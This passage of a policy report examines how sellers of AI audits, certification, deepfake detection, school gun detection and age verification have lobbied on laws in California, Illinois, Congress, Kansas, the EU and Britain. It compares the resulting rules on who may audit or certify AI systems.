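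The Chamber and TechNet argued that California was the wrong place to start. The Chamber wanted the state to follow national and international standards, because small businesses might struggle with a different audit regime in each state. TechNet pointed out that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions of independent verification, and that the states might define good practice in incompatible ways. Accreditation through international standards bodies would avoid this, though it could take years.

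BSA went further and questioned whether audits were the right remedy. It argued that different AI systems pose different risks, and that a general framework for auditors "risks predetermining" the solution before legislators have identified the problem. It preferred impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system. These are cheaper and can start immediately, but no outsider checks the company's work. BSA's members would be among the companies paying for audits.

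BSA's objection is close to one that Yandle's work suggests, that officials may choose a product because it is easy to require rather than because it reduces harm. The objection is fair against a law that orders the same audit for every AI system, but weaker against AB 1405, which orders no audits, or against a requirement limited to one well-understood risk.

The prematurity argument is more convincing for testing methods than for conflict-of-interest rules. Tests for dangerous abilities in advanced models change quickly, so a statute that fixed a particular test might soon be out of date. But lawmakers don't need an agreed method for testing chatbots to see that a firm should not audit a control it designed. California roughly followed this division in the end. It wrote basic conflict rules into AB 1405, left the methods to existing standards, and gave its agency until 2028 and 2029 to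 prepare.

Waiting also creates a problem that the trade groups did not discuss, because people will not spend years learning to audit AI if they doubt that anyone will pay for it. A mandate could attract them, as Oakland Privacy expected, but audits would probably be poor until enough of them had trained. A law could address both problems by requiring audits from a date a few years ahead, starting with the largest companies.

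### Illinois, Congress and the White House

In 2026 Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, which applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures from it, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the full report, while the public gets a summary.

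OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which fits the earlier suggestion that developers may prefer an audit to limits on what they can build. Auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan, so a developer with an undemanding plan could get a good report. Illinois lets developers choose their auditors and does not license auditors. Auditors must describe how they manage conflicts of interest, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants call their own rulebook "generally accepted auditing standards", which might give them an advantage if a court ever had to decide what the phrase meant for AI.

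In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verification organization twice a year. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, issue the licenses, and withdraw them from organizations that broke the rules. The verifier would have access to unredacted documents and would judge whether the developer's plan was adequate and whether the developer had followed it.

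The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment to outside assessment, not a law, and does not define who is qualified to provide it.

| Measure | Does it require an assessment? | What the assessor examines | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Risks of an AI system or model | Organisations the state designates |
| California AB 1405 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors, with separate rules for accountants |
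| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for large developers | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Outside auditors, without a licence |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year for large developers | Compliance, and whether the safety plan is adequate | Organisations with a federal licence |
| White House accord | By voluntary commitment | Left largely to the companies and their assessors | No definition |

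The federal draft comes closest to what a vendor would want, because it makes purchases compulsory and limits the number of suppliers. It shares the idea of independent verification organizations with SB 813, but that does not show that Fathom or any other vendor supplied the text. A vendor might not welcome the draft's plan for the federal centre to review audit results, publish regular summaries of them, and discipline bad verifiers.

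These measures would require few audits in any case. If ten developers were large enough to be covered, the Illinois law would require ten audits a year and the federal draft twenty. Each might be expensive, but a few specialist firms could do them all. The much greater number of companies that use AI for hiring, lending or customer service is a larger potential market. California's register could matter more to that market, because its definition of an audit does not depend on the size of the company.

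### How the assessment firms responded

Some assessors want the stricter Californian and federal approach to spread. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, asked in her Fortune article for minimum qualifications for assessors, which the White House accord lacked. Established firms with accreditation and written procedures could meet such a requirement sooner than most start-ups. The public would be more likely to benefit too if the qualifications tested skill, for example by having assessors find flaws planted in a model. Requiring a particular accountancy licence or certificate would instead favour firms that already have one.

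California's final definitions may divide the work between two kinds of firm. AB 1405 covers audits of internal controls, which accountants already do for other purposes, while SB 813 covers organisations that can assess a model's risks. Anthropic drew the same distinction in supporting SB 813, writing that auditors check the controls needed for legal compliance while verifiers do technical assessments of the models themselves. But SB 813 is not entirely clear, because it defines a verifier as a kind of auditor that checks controls for legal compliance, then says that an organisation need not do compliance audits to register. The agency will have to decide whether a group that only tests models can qualify.

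In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that covers both kinds of work by combining a SOC 2 report on a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. The offering gives the AICPA a commercial interest in the kind of audit that its own rules govern, and from 2029 California will accept compliance with those rules in place of several of the state's own. The timing does not show that the AICPA shaped AB 1405, since an offering like this takes time to prepare and has a market even without the law.

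## Certification firms and standards committees under the EU AI Act

Unlike California, which created official lists of assessors without making anyone hire them, the European Union requires outside certification for some AI systems under its AI Act of 2024. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to private standards committees. Certification firms can therefore gain both from the rules on which systems need a certificate and from the technical standards that define what a certificate means. The main drafts of the law are public, but the committees' meetings are closed to the public, so it is much harder to find out who shaped the standards.

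### How a private standard gains legal force

The Act sets general requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. For example, the data used to train such a system must be sufficiently representative, but the Act does not define how representative is enough. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn requirements like this into technical standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them.

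If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that their systems meet the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that they don't. Companies may use other methods, but then they have to show that those methods satisfy the law. Most will probably follow the standard, so a committee's decision about how to check for bias could determine how thousands of products are checked.

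### Which systems need an outside certifier

The Act calls its outside certifiers notified bodies, because a national authority examines them and notifies the Commission that they are fit to do the work. Most high-risk systems don't need a notified body. Companies that provide AI for hiring, education or credit scoring, for example, check their own systems. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calls this self-assessment an important win for industry.

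Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. A provider can still assess the system itself if it has fully applied standards that the Commission has cited.

AI in a product such as a medical device or a toy goes through whatever procedure the law on that product requires. Many medical devices need assessment by a notified body. A toy maker can often approve its own product if it follows cited standards, but if the toy contains high-risk AI, those standards must also cover all the AI requirements.

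If a standard is missing, some companies that could have checked their own products have to hire a notified body, so standards and notified bodies are partly substitutes. Certifiers would therefore earn more if the requirements took effect before the standards were ready, though they may have other reasons for wanting an early start.

The standards were late, and national governments were late in approving notified bodies. The European Commission cited both delays in November 2025 when it proposed to amend the Act. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the requirements by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products.

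| Type of high-risk AI | Who checks it | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies cited standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
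| AI in machinery | Depends on the machinery law, which the Commission must extend to cover AI | By 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption further reduces certifiers' work, since a company can avoid an assessment by selling the same design for years.

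### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled a list by searching LinkedIn and other websites. It found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others clearly described as involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

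Companies made up 38 per cent of the list, so the majority depends on counting consultants with them. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them together because consultants need not declare whom they represent, and some of its interviewees suspected that large technology companies were paying them. The list is also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants may be overrepresented on it, because those who sell advice on the AI Act have an obvious reason to advertise their membership online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some people were more likely than others to mention it.

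The figures do not separate AI developers from certifiers. Of the 54 company representatives, at least 15 worked for five large technology companies, and two worked for DEKRA, a German testing and certification firm. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. Deloitte and EY, which both sell AI assurance, each had several people among the consultants, a separate group.

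Headcounts are a rough guide to influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees, and one expert recalled that people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to share a line manager. Only national delegations can vote on the final drafts, so the four organisations that the EU pays to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have no vote. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards.

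The Commission defended industry's majority as "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said civil society was better represented than it had been for other safety laws. It has a point, because people who have never built or tested an AI system may write requirements that nobody can carry out. The procedure also limits what one group can do, since national committees agree their positions by consensus and the head of a delegation must present the agreed position even if their employer would prefer another.

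The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, and it has intervened earlier in the process as well. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge found that it took the exceptional step of joining working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that this could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting, which is supposed to be independent of the government that uses the results.

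### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

Firms were already selling certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, when the European committee JTC 21 began work on a quality management standard for the Act. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard was also the editor of the European one. Certifiers would have benefited too, because a certificate they already sold would have gained legal weight.

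The push failed. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. The Commission also objected that ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights. According to the expert, a company using ISO's definition could have weighed harm to people against its own profits. The committee eventually agreed to review the standard line by line and depart from it where the Act required.

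This is fairly good evidence that the technology companies could not outvote everyone else. They still had a considerable advantage, because the committee started partly from existing international standards. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were very similar to international ones. Seven of those international standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies. The dispute also delayed work on quality management by over a year, which some interviewees suspected was what the companies wanted.

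### Certifying against ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the presumption of conformity with the Act, but it may reassure customers. Certification is voluntary, so certifiers need no government approval to sell it, though many buyers look for a certifier accredited by a body such as Britain's UKAS.

Accredited certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all certification of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know about it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems, which deals with the worst conflict of interest. It also identifies payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality, but allows it.

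Some national standards bodies also run certification businesses, including BSI, France's AFNOR and Ireland's NSAI. BSI runs the British committee that takes part in the European work, and owns a notified body in the Netherlands. A standards body that also sells certification could favour standards that are difficult to follow without a certificate, or could prepare its auditors before competitors have seen the final text. There is no evidence that BSI did either on AI. Its committee has 89 members, over half of them from industry, and any certifier can buy a published standard.

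Selling standards and selling certification are closely linked, even where different organisations do each. One online shop sells CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2025) beside sponsored listings for BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV under the heading "Get Certified". The document is a technical report, a type of publication that contains no requirements to certify against.

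### What certifiers asked for in 2026

Certifiers' influence is easier to trace in the 2026 amendments because certifiers published their requests. BSI (2026), writing as a notified body, ends its paper by inviting readers to discuss certification. The TIC Council (2025), the trade association for testing, inspection and certification, has more than 100 member organisations and responded on the day the Commission published its proposal. It supported "targeted simplification" but criticised a plan to stop registering systems whose own providers had judged them not to be high-risk.

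The TÜV-Verband represents Germany's technical inspection companies. The title of its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), adds "im Sinne der Prüfstellen", roughly "in the interests of testing bodies". The entry also opposes any reduction in consumer protection.

| Request | Who asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
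| Let notified bodies keep testing the data behind AI in products | BSI | Granted |
| Fix the start dates instead of tying them to the standards | BSI | Granted |
| Give notified bodies a regular part in assessments run by the EU's AI Office | BSI | Granted, for a small number of systems |
| Keep products under the Act's common requirements | BSI and TÜV-Verband | Granted, except for machinery |
| Keep registration of systems judged not to be high-risk | TIC Council | Granted, with less information to submit |
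| Give notified bodies a flexible deadline for seeking approval under the Act | BSI | Refused; existing product certifiers must apply by 28 January 2028 |

The changes favoured the certifiers, but the table is not evidence that the certifiers caused them. For instance, the Commission proposed to remove the 2024 Act's rule on testing data. BSI argued that without the rule, bias and gaps in the data could go unnoticed. The argument is sound, and members of the European Parliament would probably have thought of it without BSI. Notified bodies can also charge for the testing.

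BSI wanted fixed dates, which fits certifiers' commercial interest in an early start, but it gave other reasons. It said that open-ended delay would leave the public unprotected for longer and continue to discourage certifiers from investing in AI skills. The final dates don't depend on the standards, but they are later than those originally set in the Act. Meanwhile, other certifiers encouraged customers not to wait. SGS's *EU Unveils AI Omnibus* (2026) told clients to "act now" and presented the company as well placed to help.

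The dispute over products set certifiers against technology companies. The Act's requirements apply directly to products listed in Section A of an annex. For products in Section B, officials must first write similar requirements into each product's own law. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, called for AI requirements to be moved into the laws for each sector in its *Digital simplification package* (2025). TÜV-Verband's opposing letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (March 2026), warned that this would produce conflicting standards, timetables and tests, with no guarantee that the new requirements would ever be adopted.

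DEKRA and AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group that investigates automated decisions, both signed that letter, which went to members of the German parliament and several ministries. Their alliance resembles that of Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, though the signatories' commercial interests were obvious. The European Union eventually moved only machinery, so each side got part of what it wanted.

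BSI's request about the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises some AI systems directly, resulted in a duty to use notified bodies. The proposal said that the office "may entrust" assessments to them, and the final law says the Commission "shall entrust" them. This covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems within the largest online platforms, but only if they need outside certification. Few will, since the requirement mostly applies to biometric systems. The provider pays the notified body, but the Commission assigns the work. As Kalkar and colleagues recommend, this prevents the provider from picking a lenient assessor. It also gives BSI less freedom to compete for clients than it has elsewhere.

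Medical-device certifiers made the most openly commercial request. According to IPN's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*, they wanted the EU to ensure their "economic sustainability", perhaps by reimbursing them for extra work when manufacturers submit incomplete documents. The amendments contain no such scheme. The certifiers also cited their long experience with medical devices as a qualification for assessing AI, though European certification of those devices has had serious failures.

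The largest potential market stayed closed to certification firms. Many more organisations use AI for hiring or lending than for identifying faces, and the amendments still let providers of hiring and lending systems check themselves. If certifiers controlled the text of the Act, they would surely have changed this rule first. Researchers who do not sell certification have called for a change. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends compulsory independent audits on the grounds that self-assessment threatens transparency and fundamental rights.

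### Outside evaluation in the code of practice

Notified bodies do not check general-purpose models themselves, as distinct from the products built on them. The Act instead let developers and other groups help draw up a code of practice, under independent chairs. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they meet their obligations, but unlike a cited standard, it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

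Corporate Europe Observatory objected that developers had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. A main dispute was whether developers of the most capable models should have to let outsiders evaluate them. The arguments against a strict requirement were that evaluators were scarce and that giving them access could expose trade secrets or dangerous capabilities.

The final code, published in July 2025, makes outside evaluation the normal practice but allows two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

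The code therefore creates a market for evaluators but does not require them to hold a licence. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to offer low fees or unattractive terms. Developers that do appoint evaluators normally choose and pay them.

The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The 2026 amendments added a similar power over the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and allowed the office to recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. An auditor appointed this way would work for the regulator, and the company would pay only after the office had found a violation.

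## Sellers of detection software before legislatures

Detection firms address elected politicians more often than certification firms do, which deal mostly with officials and standards committees. Politicians tend to take an interest after a school shooting or a faked recording of a candidate. The detection firms' results have varied widely. In 2024, a seller of deepfake detectors asked Congress to require detection, but Congress still has not done so. The same year, Kansas legislators passed a budget bill listing features that only one gun-detection product had.

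### What two deepfake firms told the Senate

On 16 April 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in elections. Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI, usually to mislead people. A few months earlier, thousands of people in New Hampshire had received phone calls that faked President Biden's voice. Two of the witnesses, Ben Colman of Reality Defender and Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, ran firms that sell deepfake detection software.

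Colman asked for more in Reality Defender's testimony, which called for laws to enforce detection "where Americans consume content", presumably on social media, and to require the removal of dangerous deepfakes. Colman argued that platforms had cut the teams that dealt with abuse, and that a correction reaches only a fraction of the people who saw the fake. Those are good reasons to check content before it spreads. A duty to scan everything people post would also have created an enormous market for detection, though the largest platforms might have built their own detectors.

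Colman also praised the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill to ban deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates. Enforcing the ban would have required someone to establish that a recording was fake, though the bill would not have made anyone buy a detector.

Deep Media made a vaguer request, recommending "smart regulation" without proposing a particular rule. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, Gupta (2024) said that watermarks and metadata attached to files were useful first steps but "not sufficient" because bad actors can get round them. Gupta called detection platforms "critical" and wanted government, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to take part in detection. Government agencies are potential customers for detection software, so even this general request suited the company.

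Companies also sell the alternative that Gupta thought insufficient, which relies on provenance data. This is a record of where a file came from and how it has changed, attached by a camera or AI tool when it makes the file. Detection software looks for signs of AI in any file, but provenance only works if the maker has attached a record and nobody has removed it. Truepic, which sells provenance technology and belongs to the coalition that wrote the main standard for these records, had testified at a House hearing in November 2023. According to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, its witness said that legislation could be "powerful" and suggested that the government attach provenance records to its own communications. At the same hearing, David Doermann, a computer scientist who had managed research on the subject for the Pentagon, warned that detection was not reliable enough to be the only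 solution.

### Lawmakers preferred labels

Later bills mostly followed the provenance approach. In April 2026 three members of the House reintroduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which would require AI-made images, video and audio to carry a machine-readable label. Large platforms would have to show users the information in the label and could not remove it. S&P Global (2026) lists the software company Adobe among the bill's endorsers, along with groups such as the Authors Guild and Encode. Adobe had already committed to the kind of label that Truepic promotes. The bill would not require platforms to search for unlabeled fakes, so it would do much less for a company like Reality Defender.

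By summer 2026, no federal law required detection or provenance. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, told a Senate committee that July that there was still no national law on deepfakes. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers one part of the problem by requiring platforms to remove intimate images when the person shown complains. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), he recommended wider use of both detection and provenance.

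Ferraro's testimony also shows how vendors' statistics reach legislators through other people. It put losses from deepfake fraud at more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025, citing "an industry report" that a footnote attributes to Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. Another figure, that 26 per cent of British residents had received a deepfake call within a year, came from Hiya, which sells protection against unwanted calls. Both figures may be right, but a senator listening to the testimony would not have known that the first came from a detection vendor.

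California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 required companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool". A second law moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

The requirement was narrower than its name implied. TechInformed points out that the tool only had to recognise content from the provider's own system. Google's tool, for example, would not have to recognise an image made with OpenAI's software. The law also required each provider to put a hidden label in its output, which the tool could look for. California did not require anyone to provide a general detector, which has the harder job of examining unlabelled files from unknown sources.

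The legislature soon dropped the word "detection" as well. Senate Bill 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, renamed the product a "disclosure verification tool". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, said the original law did not accurately describe the leading provenance technologies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed a shift from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure". Nobody had registered opposition by the June hearing, so detection firms do not seem to have fought the change.

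The new law could still help some vendors. It removed the threshold of a million users, so it now covers small developers, and it lets developers comply by directing users to someone else's tool. A company with 5,000 users may well prefer that to building its own. The business would go to firms whose tools read provenance records, unless developers chose a free tool instead.

Technology companies had clearer success with the bill. Their trade group, TechNet, considered a requirement to offer visible labels unfeasible and praised its removal. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest for consumers to use. TechNet also wanted companies that license a model from a developer to be responsible for their own compliance. Under the final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), a licensee that receives notice of a violation must fix the system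 or stop using it, but the developer must still send the notice or end the licence.

California's choice may have affected Europe too. In the California State Senate's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that worked on marking and detection for an EU code of practice say the Californian act played an "instrumental role" in their negotiations. The release celebrates the act, so it probably presents the influence at its strongest.

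Reality Defender did get the result it wanted on one national question. In 2025 a House budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Colman argued in *How a 10-Year State AI Regulation Ban Could Leave Deepfake Incidents Unchecked* that the states had done more than Congress about deepfakes and that the ban would leave people unprotected. State laws could also bring Reality Defender customers, though Colman told companies to adopt detection whatever the law required. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Dozens of state attorneys general had also opposed it, so Reality Defender's contribution was probably small.

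### ZeroEyes and the Kansas criteria

ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company founded by military veterans after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, sells software that looks for visible guns in video from ordinary security cameras. Its staff check each detection before they alert the school and the police. In 2024 the company hired lobbyists in Kansas and more than a dozen other states. Kieran Carroll, its chief strategy officer, said it wanted money for its product or changes in policy (Carpenter, 2024, *Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts*).

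That February, Carroll demonstrated the software to the Kansas House committee that handles school budgets. Covering the state's 1,300 school buildings, with about 25 cameras in each, would cost $8.5 million a year. An early version of the budget bill then named ZeroEyes as the company that schools had to hire to get a share of $5 million in state grants. Legislators took the name out but put in a list of conditions. The Kansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Opinion No. 2025-2* (2025) reproduces them in full. Among other things, the software had to:

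- have customers in at least 30 states
- have a patent that covered a training database of real videos of firearms
- recognise three broad classes of firearm, with at least 300 subclasses and 2,000 permutations
- have a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology
- comply with ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two standards for information security.

*Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* (Lieb and Hanna, 2024) reports that only ZeroEyes met all the conditions. Its competitor Omnilert had software in hundreds of schools but in fewer than 30 states, and was still waiting for a patent and the federal designation. Some conditions had a sensible purpose, such as information security for a system connected to school cameras. But the number of states where a company has customers is weak evidence of whether its software can find a gun, and requiring customers in many states excludes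 new competitors almost by definition.

This is much stronger evidence of a vendor's influence than California's audit laws provide. Carpenter found that the bill's conditions matched features ZeroEyes had described to the committee or advertised on its website. The Lawrence Times' *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract* (2025) reports that the company's lobbyists had suggested either giving it the money directly or writing conditions that matched its marketing and would make it hard for rivals to win the contract. The bill followed that order, first naming the company and then describing its product.

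The company's co-founder Sam Alaimo denied paying legislators to write it into bills, and said the legislators who did so were "doing their homework" to get a vetted technology. Representative Kristey Williams, who negotiated the Kansas provision, argued that children's safety could not wait for ordinary bidding and that no other product was comparable. Both explanations are compatible with lobbying, because a legislator who has seen one impressive demonstration may sincerely believe that the product's features are the ones to require.

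Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the conditions in May 2024 but kept the $5 million for school safety. She said they removed "nearly all potential competition", according to The Independent. The state's attorney general, Kris Kobach, later gave the opinion that Kelly could not veto the conditions and keep the money. In 2025, the Senate voted to remove the money for gun detection from the budget, but negotiators from the two houses put in $10 million, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department (2025).

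| Stage in Kansas | State money | Who could supply the software |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft, 2024 | $5 million | ZeroEyes, by name |
| Bill as passed, 2024 | $5 million, also available for cameras and defibrillators | Companies meeting conditions that only ZeroEyes met |
| After the veto, May 2024 | $5 million for school safety | No conditions on gun-detection software |
| Budget of 2025 | $10 million for gun detection | The winner of competitive bidding, which was ZeroEyes |

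The bidding rules were better than the 2024 conditions because they set a standard for the software's performance. Bidders had to show that their software found at least 90 per cent of visible guns, with no more than 5 per cent false positives, according to The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025). ZeroEyes beat two other companies, and High Plains Public Radio's *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software in Kansas* (2026) reports that schools could apply for funding from January 2026. The Kansas Attorney General's *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program* limits each district to $500,000 and requires schools to buy from the vendor the state selected.

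ZeroEyes therefore lost the conditions it had lobbied for but still became the only supplier, with twice as much public money available. Its earlier lobbying had helped persuade the state to set aside money for this one kind of product, though it may have been chosen simply because it made the best bid. Schools had other uses for the money. In 2023, 188 districts had asked for $14 million from a general safety fund of $5 million. The legislature dropped those general grants when it created the gun-detection programme. At the price Carroll quoted in 2024, $10 million would cover every school building for about 14 months, after which districts would have to find the money themselves.

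Lieb and Hanna found that, as in Kansas, ZeroEyes appeared to be the only company eligible under laws in Michigan and Utah and bills that had passed in Florida and Iowa. Competitors were often ineligible because they lacked the federal designation, which Congress created in 2002 to give makers of anti-terrorism technology some protection from lawsuits. Like the credit ratings that Partnoy studied, the designation became more valuable when governments used it for another purpose. Ross Wilburn, an Iowa legislator, objected that it was never meant to give one company an advantage.

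Iowa responded by giving companies until July 2025 to obtain the designation, which made the rule easier for competitors to meet. Missouri's Republican governor vetoed $2.5 million in grants that ZeroEyes had supported, according to ABC News' *Missouri governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems*. In late 2026, ZeroEyes told Iowa schools in *Funding & Grants* that it met the state's requirement, and advertised $3 million for gun-detection software in Michigan. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2026) covers federal lobbying from 11 February.

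### Thorn and the scanning of private messages

Thorn was looking at a larger market, because the child-abuse regulation that the European Commission proposed in May 2022 would have covered messaging and hosting services throughout the EU. Thorn's product, Safer, compares files with a database of known abuse images and uses AI to look for new ones. The proposal would have let authorities order a service to detect both kinds of image, as well as adults' attempts to groom children.

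Thorn campaigned for the proposal and had good access to the people behind it. In 2023 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network published correspondence in which the commissioner responsible, Ylva Johansson, asked Thorn shortly before the launch to help make it a success. Thorn also hired a former official of Europol, the EU's police agency, and the European Ombudsman later criticised Europol's handling of the conflict of interest.

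This establishes a close relationship, but it doesn't show that Thorn supplied any of the text. Children's charities also wanted compulsory detection, and the Commission had its own reason to propose it, since companies could otherwise stop scanning whenever they liked. The proposal was also not ideal for a vendor, because it would have created an EU centre to offer free detection software to online services. The centre might have become Thorn's largest customer, or it might have taken away Thorn's other customers.

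Compulsory scanning of everyone's messages then met strong opposition from people who considered it mass surveillance and a threat to encryption. By June 2026, neither of the EU's two legislative bodies was asking for it. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to let services choose whether to scan all users, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). The Parliament wanted compulsory scanning, but only of suspects.

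In July the EU restored its expired temporary permission for voluntary scanning. Executive Digest's *UE prolonga até 2028 regras para deteção de abuso sexual infantil online* (2026) gives the permission's new end date as April 2028. Thorn benefits because services that choose to scan can still buy Safer, but a legal duty on every service would have been worth much more to it.

### Age-verification firms in Britain and America

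Age-verification firms check whether a person online is old enough to use a site, for example by estimating age from a photograph or checking an identity document. In 2017 Britain's Parliament passed a law requiring such checks on pornography sites. The Age Verification Providers Association, to which many of the firms belong, started in 2018, while the country was preparing to put the requirement into effect. The government abandoned the requirement in October 2019, and several firms that had invested in the market they expected it to create took the government to court.

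Britain tried again with the Online Safety Act. The 2021 draft covered sites where users post material but left out many commercial pornography sites. The trade association, children's charities and the parliamentary committee that examined the draft all wanted the government to close the gap, which it did in 2022. The charities probably influenced the decision more than the trade association did, since ministers had more to fear from a charity's criticism than from a vendor's.

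Since July 2025, sites that allow pornography have had to use checks that are "highly effective" at identifying children. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts several methods, including face scans, identity documents and bank records. Unlike the Kansas conditions, the Act therefore left many firms able to compete for the large market it created. By the end of 2025, about half of US states also required age checks on pornography sites, and Australia had banned children under 16 from having accounts on the main social media platforms.

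A California law that takes effect in 2027 shows how legislators can protect children online without giving age-verification firms much to sell. It requires operating system makers to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and then pass an age range to apps. Nobody has to check a document or a face, so a child can lie, but the arrangement is cheap and exposes less personal information than those checks would. Google and Meta both supported the law.

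### What the firms say in their defence

Detection firms argue that they see threats before most legislators do. ZeroEyes told the Kansas committee that its alerts had led directly to about a dozen arrests in 2023. A government without its own detection system could not have produced that figure. The figure does not measure how often the alerts were wrong, and a company is not obliged to volunteer that information.

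Legislators also invite the firms to appear. Colman thanked the senators for requesting Reality Defender's presence, and Williams invited ZeroEyes to Kansas. Carpenter reports that the Kansas hearing was "informational", which meant that competitors and critics had no opportunity to speak. ZeroEyes also hired four lobbyists in the state, who could bring the company to legislators' attention.

The most persuasive defence of vendors' lobbying is that people with no product to sell often want the same rule. In March 2026 Georgia's legislature was considering a bill to require every public school to install weapons detection at its entrances. Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, describes tearful testimony for the bill from students at Apalachee High School, where a gunman killed four people in 2024. The bill's sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the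 district that includes the school, and this connection explains the bill at least as well as any lobbying by vendors. The bill also allowed ordinary metal detectors as well as AI systems, so it did not favour a single supplier.

Victims and vendors can still want different things. The students wanted to be safe at school, and weapons detection was the option available to them. A hearing about one product is a poor place to compare it with other ways of making schools safer. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, told Blad that states may pay for the equipment but not for the staff, software contracts and upkeep it needs. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security for a Maryland county, called AI weapons detection "absolutely wonderful" but thought it was probably not the priority for 95 per cent of schools, which may need better door locks or more staff first.

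## What compulsory security certification achieved

Lawmakers who require weapon detectors or AI audits assume that these products reduce harm. Most of their rules are too recent to show whether that is true, but computer security offers more than twenty years of similar experience. Laws seldom require an outside security check, but it is compulsory in practice for many businesses, mainly because banks, customers and government buyers refuse to deal with companies that haven't had one.

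### Payment cards

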